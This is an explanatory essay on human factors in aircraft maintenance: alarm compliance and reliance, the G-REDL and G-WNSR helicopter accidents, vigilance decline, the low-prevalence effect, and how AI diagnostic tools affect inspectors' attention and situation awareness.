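The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the system raises an alert, and *reliance* means carrying on as normal when it doesn't. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance. For example, a planner who has replaced three healthy pumps because of false alarms would hesitate over a fourth alert, while a planner whose pump failed without warning would start checking pumps that have no alert.

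In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), most volunteers responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If engineers did the same in the example above, they would investigate about 4 per cent of alerts and ignore nearly all the real ones. But the result comes from volunteers at a computer task and may well not apply to maintenance staff, who usually have to record what they did about an alert.

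False alarms may do more damage than misses. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. This may be because people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

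Frequent false alarms may not lead people to ignore true ones in real work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

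The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and judge each alert for themselves, whereas an engineer reading a vibration number can't see the gear. If this explains the difference, a high false-alarm rate does the most harm where people have no quick way to check an alert, and adding a cheap follow-up inspection may help more than raising the alert threshold. Neither the experiments nor the study of controllers tested this in maintenance.

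### The particle in G-REDL's gearbox

On 1 April 2009, the helicopter G-REDL was carrying fourteen passengers and two pilots from an oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the main rotor came off, killing everyone on board. One of the gearbox's eight second-stage planet gears had cracked from fatigue.

Eight days earlier, on 24 March, the monitoring system had logged 667 warnings from the chip detector in the epicyclic module, but no engineer saw them. The data card had not shut down properly, possibly because it was full. When that happened, the ground computer kept all the data but displayed no alerts and printed no health report. The operator knew of the card problem but not of its full consequences.

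The card worked the next morning, and an engineer saw an alert from the same detector, but the helicopter had already left on another flight. Its previous pilots had noticed nothing unusual, so the operator let the flight continue but took the helicopter off the rest of the day's programme. When it returned, engineers inspected the gearbox's chip detectors and found them clean. The newly downloaded data then showed 94 more warnings. The engineer who read them went to the hangar, removed the epicyclic detector and found one piece of metal measuring 2.88 mm by 0.8 mm.

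Up to this point the engineers had responded well. They had kept investigating a warning after an inspection found nothing wrong, and they now planned to replace the whole gearbox.

The particle had come from the gear that later failed, but it seemed to have a harmless explanation. The operator had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and on other helicopters that job had left metal particles behind. The engineers decided by eye that this particle was silver or cadmium plating, which was unimportant according to the manufacturer's procedure. The procedure described the types of particle in words, without pictures.

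A false alarm made things worse. The same data showed an abnormal trend on a different gear, which the manufacturer later traced to an anomaly in the ground computer. The engineers thought they had a complex gearbox problem and phoned the manufacturer. The manufacturer's specialist believed the particles came from another part of the gearbox, and the manufacturer assumed the engineers had already done the inspections in the manual. The engineers thought the emailed advice covered everything they needed to do. So nobody opened the epicyclic module, where a ring of magnets might have held more particles.

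Jarvis and Sleight think that if the engineers had found only the particle, they would probably have followed the right manual tasks without calling anyone. So besides taking up people's time, a false alarm can change how they interpret a true alert that arrives at the same time.

The operator cancelled the gearbox replacement and checked the detectors and the data every time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. For about 31 flying hours there were no more particles and no alerts. Correctly identifying the particle might not have prevented the accident, because for such a small amount of steel the manual required 25 flying hours of close monitoring, and the operator did something similar. Opening the module offered a better chance of preventing the accident.

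A lower vibration threshold would not have helped. GE Aviation reanalysed vibration data from the helicopter G-REDL with its anomaly detection method and found nothing related to the failing gear, although wrong speed ratios in the original software had made some bearing indicators invalid. The manufacturer told investigators that it relied mainly on detecting metal debris to monitor these bearings. In the cases of bearing damage reviewed between the accident and August 2010, the vibration data showed no change.

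On the last flight, the chip detector registered metal about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but it had no indicator in the cockpit. The first warning came on two and a half seconds after the co-pilot told the company by radio that the helicopter was serviceable.

The investigators never established why the system had logged so many chip warnings in March. They listed three contributory factors: the engineers' actions on 25 March meant the particle was not recognised as a sign of damage, the monitoring gave no further indication after that day, and the ring of magnets made debris harder to detect. They didn't mention automation bias, and their account gives little reason to add it, since the engineers had the particle in front of them and misjudged it.

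### The chart on G-WNSR's ground computer

The vibration data from G-WNSR, an S-92A helicopter, did contain a strong signal. On 27 December 2016, a bearing in the helicopter's tail rotor controls was failing, and by the end of the day's flying the reading for the tail gearbox had reached just over 17, against a limit of 1.75.

That evening a licensed engineer in Aberdeen, whom the AAIB calls Engineer A, downloaded the data. The main program showed only green results. He then ran the separate tail gearbox tool, which drew a chart but didn't display an alert when a reading passed the limit. The chart stretched its vertical axis to fit the highest reading, so the red limit line was near the bottom instead of near the top, where he was used to seeing it.

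Engineer A had never seen a reading over the limit, but he noticed that the line was in an odd place. He and a colleague thought this probably meant a reading was too high, and they tried to zoom in to see by how much. In this tool, the zoom worked only if the user dragged the mouse down and to the right. The main program also accepted a drag up and to the right, and nobody had documented the difference. After several failed attempts, they began to think a software glitch might explain the chart.

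Engineer A decided to tell his supervisor about the chart before releasing the helicopter. He had left work for an hour that evening to meet the police about an attempted break-in at his garage, and the police reported that he seemed upset. He did the rest of the maintenance, completed the paperwork at about 23:45 and forgot to mention the chart.

Other safeguards didn't make up for this. The operator's flowchart for reviewing the data left out the tail gearbox reading. A support team in Norway found the high readings the next day and called Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident. Nine of the 12 new readings from the first flight that morning were over the limit, but they stayed on the data card.

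As the helicopter G-WNSR lifted off from its first platform, it swung 45 degrees to the right. The crew attributed this to the wind. Minutes later, about four feet above the next helideck, they lost control of which way the helicopter pointed. It landed heavily, kept turning and came to rest near the edge of the deck. None of the eleven people on board was hurt.

The choice of threshold made no difference here, since 17 is far above both 1.75 and 2.5. The newer software would have listed the high readings on its first page, but the operator was still trialling it. The AAIB concluded that the problem was missed because of human performance limitations and the design of the ground computer's display. It also listed as contributory factors the undocumented zoom behaviour and staff not always using the recommended method of viewing data.

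Engineer A seems to have seen too few alerts from the tool to know what a real one looked like. He hadn't become used to false alarms, and automation bias doesn't explain this case well because he suspected that something was wrong.

The AAIB made two recommendations about getting monitoring data to people sooner. The first high reading came about three and a half operating hours before the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, and the helicopter landed twice in that time without anyone downloading the data. Faster data would be valuable when a part is failing within hours, but in this case the engineers already had the reading the night before the accident.

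### Alert quality in airline service

Airlines now use AI-based prediction on a much larger scale than these helicopter operators did. Delta's Alice Belcher told a conference in April 2026 that the airline had data for 1,000 aircraft and 2,200 engines. If a model checked each engine once a day and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the healthy ones, staff would receive about 44 false alerts a day for engines alone. No maintenance department would tolerate that for long, so a system in everyday use presumably has a much lower false-alarm rate, checks less often or filters its alerts before most staff see them.

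Aviation Week's account of that conference includes no figures for false alarms or misses from any of the airlines represented. Nicole Austin of Alaska Airlines said that several airlines had installed automated bag drops to reduce staffing at check-in, but a former employer of hers had to add staff to support them. A monitoring system with too many false alerts could also force a maintenance department to add staff. Austin's team runs small trials before handing a technology over, and a trial of an alerting system should count the hours people spend on false alerts.

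A single success rate from an airline would be hard to interpret. A system could miss half of all faults even if 90 per cent of its alerts led to a confirmed defect (a positive predictive value of 90 per cent), and one that detected 90 per cent of failures could still raise 20 false alerts for every true one. A useful report would include the number of checks, true alerts, false alerts and failures without an alert, along with the threshold in use at the time. It would also identify who decided that a defect was real, since a workshop can pass a faulty part.

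The helicopter industry has known for years that these figures are hard to collect. In GE Aviation's trials for the CAA, the researchers couldn't obtain any workshop reports on the gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal debris. GE Aviation said this was seriously hindering development of the analysis. Jarvis and Sleight recommended that the CAA amend its guidance on vibration monitoring to include a process for returning such reports to operators.

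Engineers need those reports as much as developers do, because they can get better at diagnosis only if they learn what the workshop found. After a gearbox failure on another Super Puma, described in the AAIB's *Eurocopter AS332-L2, Super Puma, G-JSAR*, investigators expected the people who review monitoring data to diagnose faults better with experience and to remove failing parts sooner.

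## How attention declines when defects are rare

Engineers learn to recognise faults by seeing them, but in a healthy fleet they see very few. After a long run of results that show nothing wrong, planners and inspectors are more likely to miss the next real defect, even if they distrust the software and mean to check its output properly.

Monitoring fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when people watch for rare defects, and researchers call its measured effect the *vigilance decrement*. Even a well-rested inspector can develop it within half an hour. Sleepiness is a separate problem caused by too little sleep or by working at the wrong hour, and it can affect a mechanic in the middle of an absorbing repair. Weariness with false alarms is also distinct and sets in when a system raises too many alerts.

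### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signs of submarines as their patrols went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on workload.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. On either count, no more than 1 per cent of the pointer's movements were skips.

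Detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Shalev calls the decline drastic, which seems a strong word for that figure. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered fully. Others improved sharply when a telephone message interrupted them after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. It made no difference to stress the importance of the watch by warning people beforehand that a (pretend) aircraft would enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals then.

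Many later experiments found the same decline. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. If this applied to someone reviewing 600 drone photographs of one aircraft in 40 minutes, most of the decline would happen before they finished.

### Why people detect less

An inspector who misses more defects late in a session may have become worse at telling a defect from a harmless mark, or less willing to report a doubtful one, or may simply have stopped looking at some of the images. Signal detection theory separates the first two possibilities. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, measures how well a person tells defects from everything else. The *criterion*, $c$, measures how much evidence they want before reporting a defect. In the simplest version of the theory,

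$$P(\text{hit}) = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under a bell curve up to a given point. The table applies these formulas to an imaginary inspector who starts with $d' = 2$ and $c = 0$.

| What has changed | Defects reported | Harmless marks reported |
|---|---|---|
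| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% |
| Wants more evidence ($c$ rises to 1) | 50% | 2% |
| Tells them apart less well ($d'$ falls to 1) | 69% | 31% |
| Doesn't look at 3 images in 10 | 59% | 11% |

False alarms could in principle reveal the cause, because here they rise only when sensitivity falls. But people on watch raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. A stricter criterion then shows up only as fewer hits, which looks just like a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, treats the problem as a main reason psychologists still disagree about the cause.

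One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. Another is that watching is too easy, so alertness drops or the mind wanders. A third is that people start by overestimating how common the signals are, then report fewer as they learn that signals are rare. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the third theory.

If tiredness from effort causes the decline, faster and harder tasks should produce a steeper one, and some do. In an experiment by Parasuraman (1979), people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each sound with their memory of earlier ones. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity fell only in the group that had to rely on memory at the fast rate. A reviewer with four seconds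 for each drone photograph would be working at the slower rate, though judging from memory whether paint has faded is more like the loudness task.

Other results fit the theory that watching is too easy. Adams and colleagues gave people complicated displays with between 6 and 36 places where a signal could appear. Performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though people still missed a fair number of signals. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, performance declined almost from the first signal, so complexity evidently doesn't always have the same effect.

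Studies disagree about whether sensitivity falls during a watch. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that it usually did. Thomson and colleagues challenged this view in 2016 with a task in which people watched for words naming four-legged animals. They added a few lures, such as names of animals without four legs, to produce more false alarms. When they compared only the targets and the lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found reduced sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Other researchers then applied that method to a larger dataset and found lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity.

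According to the review, no single explanation covers every case, and several causes often operate together. The best-supported change is that people become more inclined to answer "nothing there". This is fairly good news for inspection, since an inspector who still sees the faint patch could in principle be persuaded to report it.

### Missing more of what is rare

The *low-prevalence effect* means that people searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It depends on how often targets appear, so it can affect an inspector who has just started work.

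Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005, using simulated airport baggage screening. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Only the frequency of the targets had changed; they were no harder to see.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The size of the shift is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most experiments set the low rate between 2 and 5 per cent, and few tested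 rates below 1 per cent, such as the 4 in 1,000 for wet rudder panels.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Like aircraft inspectors, both groups look for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, about the same as the assumed rate for wet panels.

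Laboratory experiments may overstate the problem for aircraft inspectors, because participants in many of them learn after each image whether they were right, while inspectors seldom get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in experiments with feedback. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms an "absent" answer, which encourages people to give it again. In one set of experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells, rarity made both novices and experts more reluctant to report one when they received feedback, but had no significant effect on either group without it. In some classification tasks without feedback, people start counting borderline cases as targets when real ones are rare. An inspector who rarely sees real dents might similarly start reporting shallow waves in the skin.

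However, an experiment without feedback still found that people missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search online for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the 1,420 searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the rarity of the targets explained little more.

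Dewis and colleagues were surprised by this, and they don't claim that mind-wandering explains the whole effect. Their caution is justified, because they randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but couldn't control whose minds wandered, so something else might have caused both the wandering and the misses. The misses may also have more than one cause, since people answered "absent" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds had wandered. Some misses may therefore come from giving up the search too soon. Habit may contribute too, because someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again before thinking.

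It can be sensible to demand more evidence for something rare. If $p$ is the base rate, the standard that costs least in the long run is

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be with a defect than without one before an inspector should report it. If half of all panels are wet, and missing a wet panel is as bad as ordering an unnecessary second scan, the threshold is 1. If only 4 in 1,000 panels are wet, it rises to 249. But if missing a wet panel is also 249 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold returns to 1, and the inspector should be as ready to report a doubtful patch as if half of all panels were wet. Inspectors who learn their threshold from long runs of clean images would adjust it for how rare defects are, but not necessarily for how bad a crash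 would be.

### How an AI filter changes the base rate

An image tool can make defects more or less common among the images an inspector sees, depending on which ones it passes on. In the earlier example of 5,000 rudder panels, the tool marks 19 of the 20 wet ones. Suppose it also wrongly marks 2 per cent of the dry ones, about 100.

| Images the inspector reads | Number of panels | Wet panels | Base rate |
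|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, without the tool | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Only the marked ones | 119 | 19 | 16% |
| Only the unmarked ones | 4,881 | 1 | 0.02% |

An inspector who reads only the marked images finds water in about one of every six. The low-prevalence effect should be weaker than it was without the tool, though Caruso and colleagues would still count 16 per cent as low. Among the unmarked images, water is about one-twentieth as common as it was in the full set. The remaining wet panel may also be harder to recognise than most, since the software has already marked the obvious ones.

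Some tools deal with clear damage automatically, for example by sending every large dent straight to the repair planner. The remaining images, which go to the inspector, contain fewer and fainter defects. A tool that clears only the plainly sound images raises the proportion of defective ones among those the inspector sees. An airline that says its software "removes the easy cases" needs to specify whether it means easy defects or easy clean images.

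Attention can decline even if the software doesn't bias the inspector's judgement. If it hid its marks and only sorted the images into two piles, the inspector would soon learn that one pile almost never contains a defect. Extra checking of that pile, as a safeguard against the tool's misses, therefore requires attention when people are least likely to provide it.

### Crack size and the inspector

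Whether an inspector finds a crack also depends on its size. Engineers describe this with a *probability of detection* curve, which gives the chance of finding a crack of each length. One common form is

$$\text{POD}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + (a_{50}/a)^{k}}$$

Here $a$ is the crack length, $a_{50}$ is the length at which the inspector finds half the cracks, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The table compares two imaginary inspectors, both with $k = 4$. Inspector A finds half of all 2 mm cracks, and inspector B finds half of all 3 mm cracks.

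| Crack length | Inspector A finds | Inspector B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 6% | 1% |
| 2 mm | 50% | 16% |
| 3 mm | 84% | 50% |
| 4 mm | 94% | 76% |
| 6 mm | 99% | 94% |

The difference grows over repeated inspections. Suppose a crack is 2 mm long at the first inspection, 3 mm at the second and 4 mm at the third. If the inspections are independent, inspector A will miss it all three times in about 1 case in 200, and inspector B in about 1 in 10. An inspection interval that is safe for A may therefore be too long for B.

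In the 1990s the FAA had Sandia National Laboratories test how reliably people inspect aircraft by eye. In the benchmark study, which Spencer reported in 1996, twelve airline inspectors examined a Boeing 737 kept for research and sample panels containing known cracks. Some inspectors found considerably more defects than others.

Tests of this kind may also overstate every inspector's performance. People who know they are taking a test expect to find cracks, and sample panels contain far more of them than an ordinary fuselage does. If the low-prevalence effect applies, an inspector who finds 90 per cent of the 4 mm cracks in a trial will find a smaller share in the hangar. Trials in which an inspector and an AI tool review a set of images may overstate performance for the same reason if damage is common in the set.

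According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human Factors in Aircraft Maintenance and Inspection* (2002), old airframes add to the inspection burden because they need careful checks for fatigue and corrosion, the signs of which are often subtle. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 operating flight 243 in Hawaii lost about 18 feet of skin from its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the airline's maintenance programme had not detected serious fatigue damage and failed bonding in the fuselage joints.

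The NTSB's 1989 report describes how inspectors moved along the top of the fuselage on scaffolding with a bright light, checking rivet after rivet for tiny cracks. They sometimes wore ropes tied to the hangar rafters in case they fell. The Board considered this work very tedious even in good light and comfortable temperatures, and thought it natural that an inspector who had checked many rivets without finding a crack would stop expecting one.

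That is close to what psychologists later measured as the low-prevalence effect, although the Board was judging the task and hadn't tested anyone's attention. No AI was involved, but software that reads images of the rivets could spare people the ropes and much of the tedium. If someone still had to review the rivets it passed as sound, they would still face a long run of clean results.

### Night work

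An inspector on a night shift may have to cope with both sleepiness and monitoring fatigue, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

Researchers often measure the effects of lost sleep in the laboratory by having people press a key as soon as a timer starts. After a shortened night or a night with no sleep, people react more slowly and have more lapses, even in tests lasting three minutes. Sleepiness can therefore impair attention even during a short task. A break that would refresh a bored inspector in the afternoon may do less for one who has been awake since the previous morning.

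Accident reports connect fatigue with maintenance more directly. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2011 helicopter crash near Las Vegas that killed five people. The NTSB found that maintenance staff had not followed the rules on reusing a self-locking nut, that a safety pin was missing or badly fitted, and that the inspection after the work was inadequate. It listed fatigue as a contributing factor, along with how the company scheduled work and technical documents that lacked detail.

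The crash is good evidence that tired people can complete both a job and the check on it without catching a mistake, but one accident isn't enough to determine how much fatigue contributed to the failure. Reaction times also don't measure how many more cracks an inspector misses at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. To measure that, an airline would have to give comparable inspectors the same panels at both hours.

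### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

The signal in Mackworth's test was a pointer briefly skipping a step, so anyone who glanced away could miss it. A crack stays in place, and an inspector can look twice, walk around the panel or fetch a better lamp. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the research in 1971 and concluded that detection doesn't decline over a watch when signals last. On this evidence, the classic vigilance decrement probably overstates how much detection declines when someone inspects an aircraft at their own pace.

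Practice may also protect against this decline in attention. In one experiment, participants who had practised a search for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, performed steadily, while performance on a task that still needed conscious effort declined as usual. Licensed inspectors have far more practice than that, but it is doubtful that judging a faint patch in a thermography image ever becomes automatic.

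The research began, however, with a real wartime failure by trained observers whose own side's ships were at risk. Field evidence also extends beyond the war. In 1977 Swets reviewed about 30 newer studies, roughly half of them industrial, and found that people consistently became stricter about what they would report as time passed. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

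The low-prevalence effect is harder to attribute to brief signals, since baggage images and mammograms stay on the screen until the person moves on. The field evidence is uneven. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, but those figures include misses from every cause, and some weapons or tumours would be hard to see however common they were. Early laboratory studies with radiologists also had mixed results on how much rarity mattered.

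An inspector walking around an aircraft is therefore at less risk from the vigilance decrement than a person reviewing images at a pace set by a drone or watching a live screen for alerts. The rarity of defects may affect all three. Some AI tools move people from walkaround inspection to the other two tasks, so the old radar experiments could become more relevant to maintenance.

### Watching a machine's output

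In the late 1970s, FAA researchers ran an experiment with a task similar to this kind of work. They had 26 men and 26 women watch a simulated display from a highly automated air traffic control system for two hours. The screen always showed sixteen aircraft symbols, and ten times in each half-hour the letters and numbers beside one of them changed in a particular way. People took longer to notice the changes as the session went on. But the computer only displayed information, so the participants had no advice to check for errors.

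Experiments on AI advice usually don't test people over many cases in which defects are rare. In the mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, cancer was so common that the readers had good reason to stay alert. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught far fewer hidden defects when correct work came in between, but each of them did only six tasks. Caruso and colleagues mention AI cues among the things that can alter the low-prevalence effect, but they don't measure the influence of these cues in their meta-analysis.

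No published experiment seems to have had licensed aircraft inspectors review an AI tool's output for a full shift, with realistically rare defects and occasional misses by the tool. If reading the unmarked panels takes the 400 hours estimated earlier, an inspector would encounter one wet panel about every 50 eight-hour shifts. An airline that wanted to know whether its inspectors do worse in the last hour than in the first would have to plant defects among the images, or wait many years for enough cases to turn up in ordinary work.

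## How supervisors lose track of a fault and lose diagnostic skill

An alert supervisor can notice that an aircraft has a problem and still be unable to work out the cause. Sometimes the supervisor has not followed the fault because software gathered and interpreted the evidence. An afternoon with the aircraft's records may be enough to catch up. The difficulty is more serious if the supervisor has relied on software for so long that they can no longer diagnose such faults, because that skill takes far longer to rebuild.

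### One fault at three levels

Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, divides *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next.

Suppose an airliner's crew get a low-pressure warning from the same hydraulic system three times in five weeks. After each of the first two warnings, a mechanic replaces the pressure sensor, and the warning does not return for about two weeks. The real cause is that a worn plug between the sensor and the aircraft's wiring loses contact after several hours in the cold at cruising altitude. Replacing the sensor helps for a while only because the mechanic has to disconnect and reconnect the plug.

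An engineer who traced this fault by hand would find that a second sensor showed normal pressure each time, that the faulty reading dropped instantly to zero, and that all three warnings came late in long flights. A real loss of pressure would have affected both sensors, so the engineer would suspect the electrical connection. They would expect a third new sensor to last about two weeks and have the plug replaced before the aircraft flew another long route.

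Now suppose a supervisor sees only the software's conclusion, "Replace pressure sensor, 87 per cent confidence".

| Level | Engineer who traced the fault | Supervisor who sees only the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The two sensors disagreed, two new sensors have already failed to cure the fault, and it appears late in long flights | The name of a part and a percentage |
| Understanding | A connection fails in the cold | The sensor is probably faulty |
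| Anticipating | The warning will return in about two weeks, on a long flight | The fault will be gone after the repair |

The percentage might be correct for the fleet as a whole, if a new sensor fixes 87 of every 100 such warnings, but it is unreliable for an aircraft on which two new sensors have already failed to help. The supervisor could find those earlier replacements in the repair history, but the recommendation looks reasonable and contains nothing to indicate that the history matters.

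Better software would take the earlier repairs into account, and might spot the link with long flights sooner than a person. And a planner responsible for 100 aircraft never knew each one this well. But the airline loses the knowledge an engineer would otherwise have gained by tracing the fault, and would have remembered when the next warning came.

### Taking over when automation fails

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people intervene more slowly, or less well, after automation has been doing the work for a while. Slides from 2000 by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, divide the problem into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty understanding its state.

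Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, took over different amounts of the decision-making and then failed. Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Reported workload did not vary reliably with the level of automation, so being too busy is unlikely to explain the loss. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route can take in the same facts as a person who has to choose, but without relating them to each other to compare the options.

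Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Their scheme divides a task into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a hydraulic pump, these would be recording the pressure, concluding that the pump is wearing out, recommending a replacement and booking the job. In this scheme, automation increases when a machine does more of a step or moves on to a later one.

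The experiments reported their results too differently for the researchers to average the size of the effects. They used rankings instead, and measured how consistently performance rose or fell with automation. The measure they chose is Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Calculating $\tau$ involves comparing every pair of conditions in an experiment. $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and $D$ is the number in which it scored lower. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If scores rise with every increase in automation, $\tau$ is 1, and if they fall every time, it is −1. If they rise in two pairs and fall in one, it is 1/3.

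| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation usually helped while it worked and tended to make people perform worse after it broke down. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The result for situation awareness only just reached statistical significance. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments and rose in two, and there was no effect in the other four. A $\tau$ of −0.34 also doesn't measure how much worse people performed, because an experiment where they were one second slower counts the same as one where they were a minute slower.

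The meta-analysis also suggests that the damage is greatest when software goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, performance after a breakdown averaged −0.90. For an airline, this would be a reason to prefer software that reports signs of corrosion in a bay over software that decides when to inspect it. However, only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, so the average rests on very little evidence. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

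### Licensed crews and the lumberjack effect

Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In this 2019 experiment, the crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had already explained their doubts about models based on levels of automation in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

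Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation, a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures, had never failed. A valve in the simulated plant had failed instead. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show how they would cope if the aid gave them the wrong step.

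The critics also objected that the study's measure of awareness tested whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. A mechanic can know that hydraulic pressure is important without knowing that it has dropped. The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real difference. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The crews' ratings of their own experience did fit the out-of-the-loop problem.

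Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In an exchange with another researcher, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would mean that results from simple laboratory tasks can't predict how a power plant crew will perform. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unresolved whether the effect holds in complex real work.

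The critics are probably right that the experiment doesn't test what happens when an aid fails, such as when the software identifies the sensor as faulty but the fault is in the plug. But in maintenance it is more common for a part to fail while the software works, and the crews' results give some reason to think that trained people can handle that situation with a lot of automated support.

Even laboratory results don't always follow the pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people perform a dynamic control task at several levels of shared control between person and computer. As the 2014 meta-analysis coded this experiment, awareness tended to rise with automation ($\tau$ = +0.60), and performance after a breakdown hardly changed ($\tau$ = +0.03).

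### From the cockpit to the hangar

The slower decisions that Endsley and Kiris measured would matter much less in a hangar than in a cockpit. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects near the ground may have seconds to understand what the aircraft is doing, but an engineer with a recurring hydraulic fault usually has hours, and a planner deciding when to inspect for corrosion may have weeks. The engineer and planner can set the software's answer aside, read the aircraft's history, run another test or call the manufacturer.

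Supervisors have less time to investigate a fault when an airline is waiting for the aircraft. *From Classroom to Industry* (Mrusek and Douglas, 2020) describes the pressure on technicians when a serious fault keeps an aircraft on the ground. Extra time also helps only if somebody realises that they need it. An autopilot sets off an alarm when it disconnects, but after a wrong diagnosis a technician can fit a new sensor, run a successful test and close the job. A supervisor who has two weeks to investigate a hydraulic fault would then have no apparent reason to do so.

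A pilot also has most of the relevant information in the cockpit, while the evidence about a maintenance fault is usually spread across several organisations. If two mechanics at different airports replaced the hydraulic sensors, perhaps no single person ever had all the evidence, even before the airline bought any AI. An engineer who starts a shift halfway through the repair depends on what the previous shift wrote down or passed on.

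*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the idea of a human "in the loop" comes from machines that sense and act continuously. It argues that decision systems have no equivalent loop, because their information comes from many places and the outcome doesn't routinely return to each of them. The paper distinguishes a control loop, in which a person acts on the machine, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of what is happening. It describes Endsley and Kiris's work as mainly concerned with the information loop.

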